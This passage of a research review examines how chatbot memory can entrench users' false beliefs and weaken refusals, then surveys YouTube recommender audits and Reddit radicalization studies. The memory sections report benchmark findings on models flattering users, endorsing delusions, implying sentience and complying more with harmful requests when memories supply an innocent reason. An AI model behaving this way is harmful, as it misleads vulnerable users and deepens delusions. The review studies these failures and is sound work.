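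Errors seem to depend on which parts of the conversation the notes keep, not on how short the notes are. When the researchers replaced the notes with summaries of the conversation, errors fell to 45% of the original rate for science and 57% for morals, and shorter summaries did no worse than longer ones. The wording around the text matters too. Giving a model the full conversation but presenting it as stored memories raised errors on the moral questions from 12.6% to 21.4%.

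Notes can also strengthen a claim. Mao and colleagues found that in 38.8% of the runs they annotated, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by turning an opinion into a background fact. In 25.0%, the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user. Later answers agreed with the claim most often when the note had strengthened it in this way.

The way a user phrases a claim strongly affects whether an agent saves it. One agent program saved claims in 7% of runs when the user stated them as passing opinions, but in 77% when the user phrased the same claims as procedures to follow in future. The agent might never have saved the bookkeeper's suspicion if she had only mentioned it in passing, but her log put it in the form of a routine.

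In one version of the test, which resembles drift, the user mixed fragments of the claim into small talk instead of stating it at once. This barely changed how often agents saved the claim. Spreading the claim over several messages made later answers somewhat more likely to rely on it, with failure rates of up to 53.3%, compared with 49.5% when the user stated everything in the first message. Five messages are a very short stretch in which to look for drift, so the small difference is weak evidence of what months of repetition would do.

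### When the model has the right information

Better notes would not prevent every error, because models also misuse good ones. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on five tasks. In three tasks, the model should set a memory aside, for example because it conflicts with evidence. In the other two, it should use a memory, and in one of these it must first work out which of two memories is current. With three of the systems and a small model, Qwen3-8B, 61–62% of all errors came after the software had retrieved the relevant memory.

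This complicates the case against extraction, though the two findings are compatible. A system can successfully retrieve a distorted note, so some of these errors may have begun when the software wrote the note. But that can't explain all of them, because one system, A-Mem, always supplied both the memory and the evidence when the two conflicted, and the model still answered only 26% of those questions correctly.

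Xiang and colleagues also found a smaller gap between notes and full conversations than Bensal and colleagues did. On factual questions, the stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the user's mistaken memory 18.7% of the time with no history, 32.7% with the full dialogue and between 32.0% and 42.7% with the memory systems. Most of the harm from the better memory systems would therefore have occurred with a plain transcript too.

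Old notes are a particular problem when a user has changed their mind. When a user's preference had changed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated one in 16.3% of cases with the full dialogue but 41.4% with Mem0. If beliefs behave like preferences, a chatbot could return to a joint narrative that the user has let go of.

A belief can also spread to unrelated subjects. For example, a theory about invoices could affect later advice about a sister. When Mao and colleagues changed the subject of the later questions, 43.4% of runs with a saved note relied on the claim, compared with 17.8% of runs without one.

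### Where repairs work

Researchers have tried repairs at most of the steps. The percentages below come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| When | Repair | Later errors | Limit | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the note exists | The user admits the mistake in the same conversation | 42.1% → 6.9% | The user has to change her mind | Bensal and colleagues |
| While writing it | Summarise both sides instead of extracting facts | 41.0% → 12.8% | No method yet for reconciling old summaries with new ones | Bensal and colleagues |
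| While writing it | Firmly instruct the agent not to save the claim | 35.3% → 29.3% | The agent still saved it in 14.2% of runs | Mao and colleagues |
| After it exists | The user takes the claim back in conversation | 36.3% → 33.6% | The note may stay as it was | Mao and colleagues |
| After it exists | The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 36.3% → 30.3% | The user has to know about the note | Mao and colleagues |
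| While answering | Tell the agent to treat all notes as unverified | 36.3% → 27.8% | Useful notes lose weight too | Mao and colleagues |

Retracting a claim worked very well in one study and poorly in the other, probably in large part because of timing. In the test by Bensal and colleagues, the user retracted the claim before the memory system read the conversation, so the notes included the retraction. In the test by Mao and colleagues, the agent had a chance to write the claim down before it was retracted.

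Three of the six repairs work only if the user wants to correct the record. Someone in a harmful joint narrative usually doesn't, and may see the note as proof that the chatbot understands. The most important repairs for drift are therefore those the provider can make without the user's help, such as storing the chatbot's objections alongside the user's claims.

### Harmless memories and harmful requests

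Memory can also change how a model judges a user's purpose. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) gave models everyday memories about fictional people, such as their hobbies, work and plans, and then made requests that a model should refuse. None of the memories was false or malicious, but the models complied more often than they did without memories, in every combination of five models and five memory systems. The relative increase ranged from 15.8%, for a model that already complied fairly often, to 243.7%, for one whose compliance rate rose from 9.0% to 30.9%.

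Guo and colleagues call this intent legitimation, in which the memories supply an innocent reason for the request. The effect was strongest when the memories and the request shared a theme. For instance, if the bookkeeper asked how to get into a colleague's email, a note about her investigation could make the request look like part of a proper inquiry. The models in the study, which include GPT-4o, are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

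Mem0 weakened refusals least in four of the five models Guo and colleagues tested, which they attribute to its more abstract notes. However, it was the most consistently sycophantic memory system in the tests by Bensal and colleagues. Sparse notes give a model less material for excusing a harmful request, but they also leave less room for objections to a mistaken belief.

### Length without memory

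A model can also behave worse simply because a conversation is long. *DelusionEval* tests this without a memory system, using real chat histories from Moore and colleagues' collection. The histories come from 18 users who reported psychological harm. The researchers extracted 589 passages of up to 20 messages. At each user message, they gave a model the passage up to that point and had it write the next reply, which a second model then judged.

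| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the original chats | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4o, but newer or larger models were not always better. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed a delusion but almost never discouraged self-harm, so a model that scores well on one behaviour may do badly on another.

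The original replies score so badly partly because the researchers chose passages that clearly showed the behaviour in question. But most of those replies came from GPT-4o, which did much better in the replay, and *DelusionEval* suggests that some of the difference may come from features of the live product that the replay lacked, including memory across conversations. If so, the replay understates the risk in actual use.

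The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with earlier messages from the same conversation added. With 350 more messages, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. The two figures cover slightly different cases, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, and the self-harm passages come from only six people. However, a regression also showed delusional replies rising by about 4 percentage points, and replies that discouraged harm falling by about 4, for every 100 extra messages. The regression controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, so it was not merely copying its earlier replies. This adds to Mehta and colleagues' findings on chatbots' consistency with their own delusional messages.

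Length and memory are thus separate risks, and a study with real users suggests memory can be the larger one. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then gave advice on personal conflicts, with or without material from a student's chats, and the researchers measured how often the replies avoided finding fault with the person asking. A memory profile of the student raised this rate by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. In all three, the profile had a larger effect than the chats, which were far longer.

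The other two models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations unrelated to the student, which seems to be an effect of length alone. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the chats or the profile, so remembering a user does not necessarily make a model flatter them.

### What forgetting costs

The simplest remedy would be to retrieve fewer notes. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this by passing on only notes whose wording was similar enough to the question. The strictest setting reduced sycophantic failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures on questions that needed a stored fact from 20% to 97%. Having a language model pick out the relevant notes preserved more useful memories but left sycophancy almost unchanged, probably because a note about a user's belief is often relevant to the question.

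Telling a model to use memory only where appropriate also has a drawback. When Xiang and colleagues tested this instruction, the model handled conflicts between memory and evidence better, but its performance on tasks that called for personal advice or recommendations fell by 13 to 21 percentage points.

Memory can also preserve correct beliefs. When the simulated user in the study by Bensal and colleagues was right, models given notes from Mem0 and MemOS corrected about 87% of their wrong answers on moral questions, compared with 72% for models given the full conversation. A note that the bookkeeper had checked the totals and found ordinary rounding would make a later session safer than one that started without notes.

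Persistent memory can also carry warning signs forward. Without it, a chatbot would respond to someone in the eleventh week of a spiral as if it were the first day. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language grew over long exchanges with a chatbot, but that the growth slowed or reversed when the model also received a running score of such language. This worked within a conversation, and OpenAI's safety summaries apply a similar idea across conversations.

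A belief can still carry over between sessions when memory is switched off. A user can copy a timeline from the last session, or a description of the character the chatbot has been playing, and paste it into a new chat. The model then reads it as part of the conversation. Pasted text may be even harder to correct than a stored note, because the user decides what it contains and keeps the only original.

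### Evidence from live use

The benchmarks all use invented or replayed conversations, and none follows people through months of use. They can show that a saved note changes the chatbot's next answer, but not whether that answer affects the user, who might ignore it, argue or ask somebody else.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization, but personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

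The trial lasted only five days and did not measure false beliefs. The chatbot was also tamer than it might have been, because the researchers changed its instructions for all groups before the main study. They did so after noticing in a pilot that the model escalated the emotional content of some conversations.

An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, bears more directly on joint narratives. The chatbot's access to past chats made people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool, and to think that AI is conscious. It had no measurable effect on how appealing they found the chatbot or on their social and emotional health.

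## What recommender-system studies show about slow influence

Before chatbots had memory, researchers were already arguing about whether YouTube's recommender, the software that chooses which videos to offer a viewer next, slowly changed its users. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that it kept leading people from ordinary videos to more extreme ones. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, separate two versions of this worry. In a "filter bubble", the recommender offers more of what a viewer already likes, while in a "rabbit hole" the videos also become more extreme over time, which is a form of drift.

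### Selection and influence

Suppose regular viewers of conspiracy videos are more suspicious than other people. This could be due to selection, where suspicious people seek out such videos, or influence, where the videos or the system that recommends them made the viewers suspicious. Both can happen at once, since a person may choose a video, change a little and then choose differently.

To separate a recommender's influence from what people would have done anyway, researchers need a counterfactual, meaning what the same person would have watched or believed without the system. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who is looking at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Anyone who only counts clicks will credit the recommender with that visit, although she might have searched for a hat anyway.

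The same problem arises when researchers compare users of a system with non-users. The gap between them is the sum of two parts:

- influence = users' score with the system − the same users' score without it
- selection = users' score without the system − non-users' score

If a recommender system's users average 60 on a scale of suspicion and non-users average 40, the gap is 20 points. If the users would have averaged 55 without the system, its influence accounts for 5 of those points and selection for the other 15. Nobody can directly observe what users would have scored without the system, and most studies of YouTube had no good way to estimate it.

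### Following commenters and viewers

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, used comments to follow people over several years. They collected more than 72 million comments from 349 channels, including openly white supremacist "Alt-right" channels and two milder groups that critics regarded as gateways to them. They then checked where people who had commented only on the milder channels commented later. Of the people from 2017 whom they could still trace in 2018, about 12% had commented on Alt-right videos, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on large media channels.

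The comments show that people moved but not why, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. The analysis also started with people who had not yet commented on Alt-right channels, so it counted people who arrived at those channels but not those who left.

Browsing records can show movement in both political directions. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analyzed such records for 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019 in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*. When the political content people mainly consumed changed from one month to the next, they were more likely to move from right to left than from left to right. Only 36% of views of far-right videos came directly after another YouTube video, the usual route for a recommendation, while 41% came from links on other websites and 8% from YouTube's homepage, which also displays recommendations. Viewers of far-right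 channels also read more far-right material elsewhere on the web.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked for a rabbit hole within sessions, which are runs of videos watched close together. The share of far-right videos did not rise towards the end of a session, and it was no higher in long sessions than in short ones. But 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, so most could not show a rise. If someone watched one video a day, each a little more extreme than the last, no session would show the change. The monthly figures are a better test of slow change, but they cover a whole population and, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues note, reveal little about individuals or small groups.

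Small groups matter because exposure to extremist YouTube channels was very uneven. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined browsing data with surveys of 1,181 people. Most viewing of these channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment and often subscribed to them. According to a news report, *Study suggests most people watching extremist videos on YouTube* (2023), 1.7% of viewers accounted for about 80% of extremist viewing. If that means 1.7% of the whole sample, it is about 20 people.

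Subscriptions don't reliably show what viewers wanted before the recommender influenced them, because a viewer may have subscribed after it showed her the channel. What looks like selection may therefore reflect earlier recommendations. Nyhan warned in remarks published by Newswise that the findings did not exonerate YouTube, which was still hosting these videos and directing subscribers to them.

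### Testing the recommender with automated accounts

Automated accounts let researchers see what YouTube recommends, which browsing records usually don't show. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) set up 100,000 of these accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, then followed 20 recommendations in a row, always accepting the next video in the queue.

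The researchers found clear signs of a filter bubble. For very right-wing accounts, the top video on the homepage was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time. But there was hardly a rabbit hole, as the average slant of the like-minded videos that these accounts watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 along the trail, on a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). The share of recommendations from channels on lists of conspiratorial, extremist and other problematic sources did grow, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of all accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

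*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared automated accounts with real viewing records, because a real viewer with the same history might have found more extreme videos without the recommender's help.

1. They took 120 consecutive videos from a real person's record.
2. Four accounts watched the first 60, so the recommender had the same information about each of them.
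3. One account went on to watch the person's remaining 60 videos.
4. The other three followed recommendations instead, taking either the next video in the queue, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage.
5. The researchers subtracted the partisanship of each recommended path from that of the person's own path.

The study compared recommended viewing paths with real ones for 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from the far-right cluster. On average, the recommended paths were less partisan than the real ones, and the difference was greatest for people who watched the most far-right content.

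This experiment removes the person's choices and keeps the recommender, but measuring the recommender's influence would require observing the person without it. The viewing records came from people who had used YouTube with its recommendations. If earlier recommendations had shaped their tastes, the method would count those tastes as their own preferences. The results also apply only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce viewing of borderline content.

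In another test, accounts played far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. The homepage adjusted more slowly for accounts with a longer far-right history. Similarly, models using the memory systems that Xiang and colleagues tested often followed preferences that the user had already changed.

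### Why audits and browsing records disagreed

*Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, covers seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. Large studies of browsing records mostly attributed exposure to the viewers instead. Both findings can be right, because an audit with automated accounts measures what YouTube offers someone who accepts every suggestion, while browsing records show what people accepted.

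In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, problematic channels were most common about ten videos into a trail of recommendations. Few people accept that many suggestions in a row. In the browsing records from 2016 to 2019, 55% of videos belonged to sessions of four videos or fewer. The two studies cover different years, but the difference between trail length and session length is large enough to explain much of the disagreement.

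The studies also differed in how much weight they gave to people with extreme viewing habits. Haroon and colleagues deliberately created many accounts with extreme viewing histories, whereas in the browsing records only about 0.05% of users had a mainly far-right news diet in a typical month. But because YouTube is so large, an estimated 335,000 Americans a month watched at least some far-right content.

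### Experiments on people

Automated accounts and browsing records do not show whether anyone's beliefs changed. Experiments can measure this, and because they choose at random whose feed to change, the people whose feed stays the same show, on average, how the others would have turned out without the change.

Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface for four experiments. In three, people chose videos about gun control or the minimum wage from recommendations that were either balanced or tilted towards the side of the previous video. In the fourth, some people watched a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos.

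Other researchers have changed what people see on real platforms. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile or antidemocratic political posts down people's X feeds, or to add more of them. Two larger field experiments followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of choosing posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, most designed to reduce hostility between parties.

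| Experiment | People | Length | Change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 | One sitting, averaging 23 minutes | More one-sided or more extreme videos | Mostly none detectable; tilted recommendations shifted views by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | Fewer hostile posts, or more | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 colder, out of 100 |
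| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on, or off | On: views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Off: no detectable change |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Alternative rankings | Gap between feelings towards the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The most important result for drift is the asymmetry Gauthier and colleagues found between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, which they attribute partly to the accounts people follow. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm came to follow conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already had, so they still saw much of the same content. This might explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram,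 which switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. The findings also weaken the argument that subscriptions simply reflect what viewers already wanted.

The asymmetry may also reflect the fact that people had picked their original feeds themselves, since those who had chosen the chronological one may react differently to an algorithm. Even so, the result suggests that testing a chatbot by turning a feature off can miss the feature's earlier effects. A followed account, like a saved note, lasts longer than the exposure that led to it. If a company switched off memory for a month and users' beliefs stayed the same, memory could still have helped form those beliefs.

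The experiments are less clear about whether small effects add up. A 23-minute experiment can't detect a change that takes months, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. But Stray and colleagues found no larger shift after several months than Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. The comparison is loose because the two teams changed feeds in different ways, used different measures, and couldn't change feeds in mobile apps. Timing may also matter, since a field experiment covers only one period. A simulation study, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), found that switching to a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of months.

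Averages are also a poor way to find rare harm. The polarization index that Stray and colleagues used fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant with 9,386 people. If one user in a hundred had moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else had moved, the average would have changed by only 0.01 standard deviations, which the experiment would probably have missed.

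Researchers can follow individuals instead, but they soon run short of cases. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 Americans twice, a year apart, about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their views. They classed 158 people as having become substantially more extreme, but only 52 of them had enough recorded YouTube viewing to analyse. These 52 watched videos with 13% more grievance language and 6.8% more angry language than those watched by 286 people whose views had stayed roughly the same.

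Yet angry and aggrieved language in their videos fell over the year in which they became more extreme. A monitor designed to detect steadily angrier content would have missed them. The study can't separate selection from influence. Its significance tests also overstate the certainty of the differences, because they treat a huge number of resampled videos from a few hundred people as independent observations.

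### What changes when the system writes the content

A recommender chooses among existing videos that outsiders can also watch, so researchers can label a channel once and use that label when studying anyone who watches it. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, so there is no catalogue to label. Researchers can still test chatbots with invented users, but a proper equivalent of the YouTube audits would need an invented user who argues, hesitates and comes back for weeks.

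YouTube's fixed stock of videos may also explain why its recommender steered the heaviest partisans toward milder videos. Liu and colleagues found that extreme videos led to slightly milder recommendations, which they compare to regression to the mean. When someone is already watching the most extreme videos available, most of the others are milder. A chatbot has no such limit because it can always write something stranger, so this finding, the most reassuring one about YouTube, is one of the least likely to apply to chatbots. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages were the strongest influence on whether it wrote more of them.

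Chatbots also respond to objections. Someone who notices a flaw in a conspiracy video's argument has to look elsewhere for an answer and may find a rebuttal. If the bookkeeper had asked why other firms' invoices contained the same digits, the chatbot might have correctly explained that rounding works the same way everywhere, or wrongly suggested that the other firms were involved too. Recommender studies cannot show how often either would happen, since videos do not respond to viewers' questions.

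The case for selection on YouTube relied partly on evidence that viewers found similar material on other websites. The bookkeeper could not have found her story anywhere else, because she and the chatbot wrote it together. Selection could still occur earlier, if people prone to suspicion are more likely to discuss their suspicions with a chatbot. Some of them might have developed a different delusion without a chatbot, as sceptical clinicians argue.

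Viewing records consist mostly of clicks, so researchers need surveys to find out what viewers believe. Chatbots should be easier to study in this respect, because their users, like people who post on forums, often write down what they believe. Researchers can use dated chat records to see when a guess became a certainty, but the chatbot companies hold most of these records, which makes access difficult.

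Chatbot studies need counterfactuals just as much, but these are harder to construct. Researchers can replay a viewing history because a video stays the same whoever watches it. *DelusionEval* replayed real chats in a similar way, but only one reply at a time. If the chatbot had answered differently, the user would have written something else, and the rest of the record would no longer apply. A longer comparison needs either simulated users, who may not behave like real ones, or a company that randomly assigns real users to different versions of its product.

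A company could separate selection from influence whenever it introduces a feature such as memory, by delaying the feature for a random group of users. ChatGPT's expanded memory reached paying users about two months before free users got a lighter version, but people who pay for a chatbot differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would again mix selection with influence.

A randomized trial would also have to be very large to detect rare harm. Suppose harmful narratives develop in one user in 10,000 without memory and two in 10,000 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a company would need about 235,000 people in each group. Each group would be about 25 times as large as the whole sample in the experiment by Stray and colleagues.

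## What forum studies show about early signs of radicalization

Without a trial of that size, researchers can still follow individuals on public forums, where every post is dated and many people write under the same name for years. These records are the closest public equivalent of a long chat history. Most of the studies concern radicalization, the process by which someone adopts extreme ideas that may lead to violence. Many use Reddit, which is divided into separate forums called subreddits.

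A single post is weak evidence of radicalization, because someone who writes "they are hiding something" may be talking about a football club's transfer plans. With years of posts from one account, researchers can build a trajectory, a series of measurements of the same person in date order. They can compare the person with their own past instead of with an average user, and check whether a change in language came before or after an event such as a first post on a conspiracy forum.

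### What researchers measure

Most measures are simple counts. A common tool, LIWC, calculates what share of a person's words appears on each of its word lists, which cover themes such as anger or power. Every measure can rise for reasons unrelated to radicalization.

| Measure | Usual calculation | An ordinary reason for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Change in vocabulary | Share of words about crime, power or deception, or of words typical of one forum | Starting a law degree |
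| In-group and out-group language | Share of "we" words and of "they" words | A dispute with the neighbours |
| Hostility | Share of angry words, or of posts that a classifier rates as toxic | A divorce |
| Share of activity in one community | Comments on one kind of forum, divided by all comments | A new hobby |
| Loss of other interests | Fewer comments on unrelated forums, or fewer such forums | A new baby |

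The last two measures do not always change together. If a woman who writes fifty comments a month about gardening starts writing another fifty about conspiracies, half her comments are now about conspiracies, but she has not lost interest in gardening.

Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2022), in *Pathways through Conspiracy*, refined the share of activity to allow for people who use several conspiracy forums. They gave each subreddit a score *s* for how closely its users overlap with those of r/conspiracy, Reddit's largest conspiracy forum. If a person writes *N* comments, of which *n*₁ are on the first subreddit, *n*₂ on the second and so on, the person's conspiracy engagement is

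(*n*₁*s*₁ + *n*₂*s*₂ + …) / *N*.

Someone with 30 comments on forums that score 0.9 and 70 on forums that score 0.1 has an average score of 0.34. If the split later reverses, the average rises to 0.66.

### Before people join

Klein, Clutton and Dunn (2019), in *Pathways to conspiracy*, looked for signs in what people wrote before they first posted on r/conspiracy. They identified 15,370 future members from 1.1 billion Reddit comments written between 2007 and 2015. They matched each one with a user who had started on the same subreddit within 24 hours but never posted on r/conspiracy, and compared what the two had written up to the future member's first r/conspiracy post.

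The future members already used more words about crime, stealing and law than controls did, and fewer about friends. Their language was no more fearful and only slightly sadder. Much of the difference came from where they posted. 2.4 times as many future members as controls posted in political subreddits, but within those subreddits the two groups' language did not differ significantly on any of the 26 themes that distinguished them overall. Klein and colleagues conclude that people with a conspiratorial outlook mostly sought out subreddits where they would not stand out, rather than being influenced by the subreddits they joined.

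These signs distinguished future members before they joined, but the study doesn't show whether those people were changing over time. The researchers merged all of a person's earlier comments into one text, so someone who had talked about crime at a constant rate for six years looks the same as someone who began last month.

*Unifying the Extremes* (2025) comes closer to what a monitor would need. It scored the language of Reddit users over 24 months and compared people who joined a forum for incels (men who blame women for their lack of relationships) with people who joined some other forum. Scores changed significantly only among the future incels. Joining a new forum is therefore not enough to produce the pattern, though the comparison covers only one extremist community.

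In an earlier study of 6 million Reddit posts and comments, *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?*, Phadke, Samory and Mitra found that the most important social precursors of joining were direct exchanges with existing members and rejection on other forums. These factors predicted joining better than users' individual traits did.

### After they join

Habib, Srinivasan and Nithyanand (2022) studied the "manosphere", a network of anti-feminist forums, in *Making a Radical Misogynist*. From January 2015 to August 2020, they followed about 12,700 Reddit users who often discussed feminism. They matched each user who joined a manosphere forum with a non-member whose monthly scores had changed in a similar way until then.

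After joining, members mentioned feminism and related topics 65% more often than the users they were matched with. Their posts were toxic 24% more often, and they used 19% more angry words and about 11% more "they" words. They did not use more "we" words, which would suggest a growing sense of belonging to the group, another supposed warning sign.

Habib and colleagues attribute these differences to the influence of joining, but their study design can't establish that joining caused them. A man whose marriage has just ended might join such a forum and also become angrier because of the breakup, and matching users on their earlier posts can't rule that out. The 65% also partly reflects the new forum's main subject, feminism, because the scores appear to include posts made there. They caution that they are measuring changes in groups and do not use the scores to identify radicalized individuals.

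Phadke and colleagues (2022) analyzed 169 million contributions from 36,314 people, following each person from their first r/conspiracy comment until as late as December 2020. They sorted people into four paths by whether their conspiracy engagement stayed high, rose, fell or stayed low. People on the high and rising paths adopted more and more of the forums' insider vocabulary and kept returning to discussions with few participants. Those on the falling path never adopted as much of the vocabulary.

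Angry and anxious language became less common over time on all four paths. The most engaged people also moved towards general conspiracy forums, where any event can be part of a plot, rather than towards narrow ones about topics such as the moon landing. Both results contradict the usual picture of radicalization, and a monitor that relied on growing anger or a shrinking range of topics would have missed these people.

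Phadke and colleagues suggest that early use of insider vocabulary may predict who stays. Their method can't yet give early warning because it needs each person's complete record, both to sort people and to divide their comments into ten equal batches. Nobody can know that a comment belongs to someone's third batch, for example, until the record has ended.

### A forum can change when its members don't

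In *The temporal evolution of a far-right forum*, Kleinberg, van der Vegt and Gill analysed about a million posts made between 2001 and 2015 by 41,741 users of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They counted a post as extremist if it contained a racial slur and a swear word and had a negative tone. The share of such posts rose in steps, from 16% in the first years to nearly 26% between 2009 and 2011, then fell to 23%. The measure is crude (the list of slurs includes "bee-keeper"), but they applied it the same way to every year.

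A forum's share of extreme content can rise without anyone becoming more extreme, for example if the mildest members leave and the rest write as before. Kleinberg and colleagues mention an earlier study of a Canadian right-wing forum. The forum as a whole became steadily more radical over the years, but individual members' radical posting declined during their first two years.

*Exploring the Evolution of Posting Behavior and Language Use*, by Litterer, Scrivens and colleagues, followed individual Stormfront users through their first twelve months, which covered the whole time that 75% of them were posting. How often these users posted, swore and made threats did not change relative to the average user in the sample. This comparison would miss an increase shared by all users, but it does not support the idea that members typically start out milder than others and then become more extreme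 than them.

A forum's emotional tone is also a poor guide to radicalization. *Triggered* (2026) compares the tone of 19.6 million posts from Stormfront and an incel forum with that of Reddit's r/News. Stormfront scored highest of the three for joy and positive sentiment.

### From groups to individuals

A difference between two large groups can be statistically reliable but too small to help much in judging one person. In the study by Klein and colleagues, the largest difference was in words about crime, where the two groups' averages were 0.45 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d* = 0.45). If both groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, the best possible cut-off classifies about 59% of people correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

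Combining many weak signs works better. In *Among Us*, Corso, Russo and colleagues (2025) used 510 million comments from 22 popular subreddits between 2013 and 2023. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier on 110 language features to distinguish users who had ever commented on r/conspiracy from those who hadn't. The classifiers' median accuracy was 87%. The same method was 69% accurate for users of a men's rights forum and 60% for users of a general question forum, so r/conspiracy users' writing seems unusually distinctive.

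But the 87% accuracy doesn't measure how well the classifier would work as an early warning, because the researchers averaged each person's comments over the whole period, including any written after the first visit to r/conspiracy. A single comment there put someone in the target group, even if its purpose was to debunk a theory. Half of the people in each test belonged to that group, so the result doesn't show how often a flag would be right where such people are rare.

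The same kind of user also writes differently in different subreddits, so a single classifier for all of them was up to 17 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained for each one. A chatbot monitor would have a similar problem across subjects. The bookkeeper, for example, would write differently about spreadsheets than about her sister.

Insider vocabulary has failed to generalize in a more basic way. The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) describes a 2013 study by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues of how members' language changed in two online communities of beer reviewers. New members first adopted the community's current expressions, then stopped adapting while the community's language kept changing. According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a summary of the study, members typically stopped adapting a third of the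 way through their time there, whether they stayed one year or ten. The researchers could therefore use early changes in language to predict how long someone would stay.

Two years later, *All Who Wander* (2015) looked for the same pattern among people active in many communities and did not find it. When the analysis included common content words, these users' language kept moving closer to each community's. Users who were about to leave a community imitated its language better than those who stayed, roughly the reverse of what Phadke and colleagues later found on conspiracy forums.

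Insider vocabulary isn't a sign of harm, even when it shows commitment. *Computational Sociolinguistics* also describes a breast cancer forum whose long-standing members used its jargon and wrote with familiarity and emotional involvement. Those members had found support there. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year will likewise have private shorthand with it, mostly about everyday topics such as work or dinner.

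### Extreme words and violent acts

Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, was a Stormfront user. Cases like his can make violence look like the end of a series of increasingly extreme posts. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) uses this model to propose software for analysts that would track a person's statements over time, from normal behaviour through growing extremity to an attack.

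In *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism Among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, Scrivens compared Stormfront posts by right-wing extremists who had been violent with posts by others who had not. The non-violent group posted more about ideology and personal grievances, and more of their posts seemed to prepare for violence or urge others to it. Scrivens suggests that violent people may hold back because they fear that the police or anti-racist groups are reading.

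Scrivens advises analysts to worry less about users whose posts contain many signs of extremism and more about those whose posts contain few. The first half of this advice is sound because the most vocal people on a forum may be its propagandists, but the second half is hard to apply because a user with few signs looks like almost everyone else. Scrivens offers a narrower clue in the posts about mobilizing for violence, where terrorist symbols and slogans were the most common sign in the violent group, while the non-violent group mostly urged others to act.

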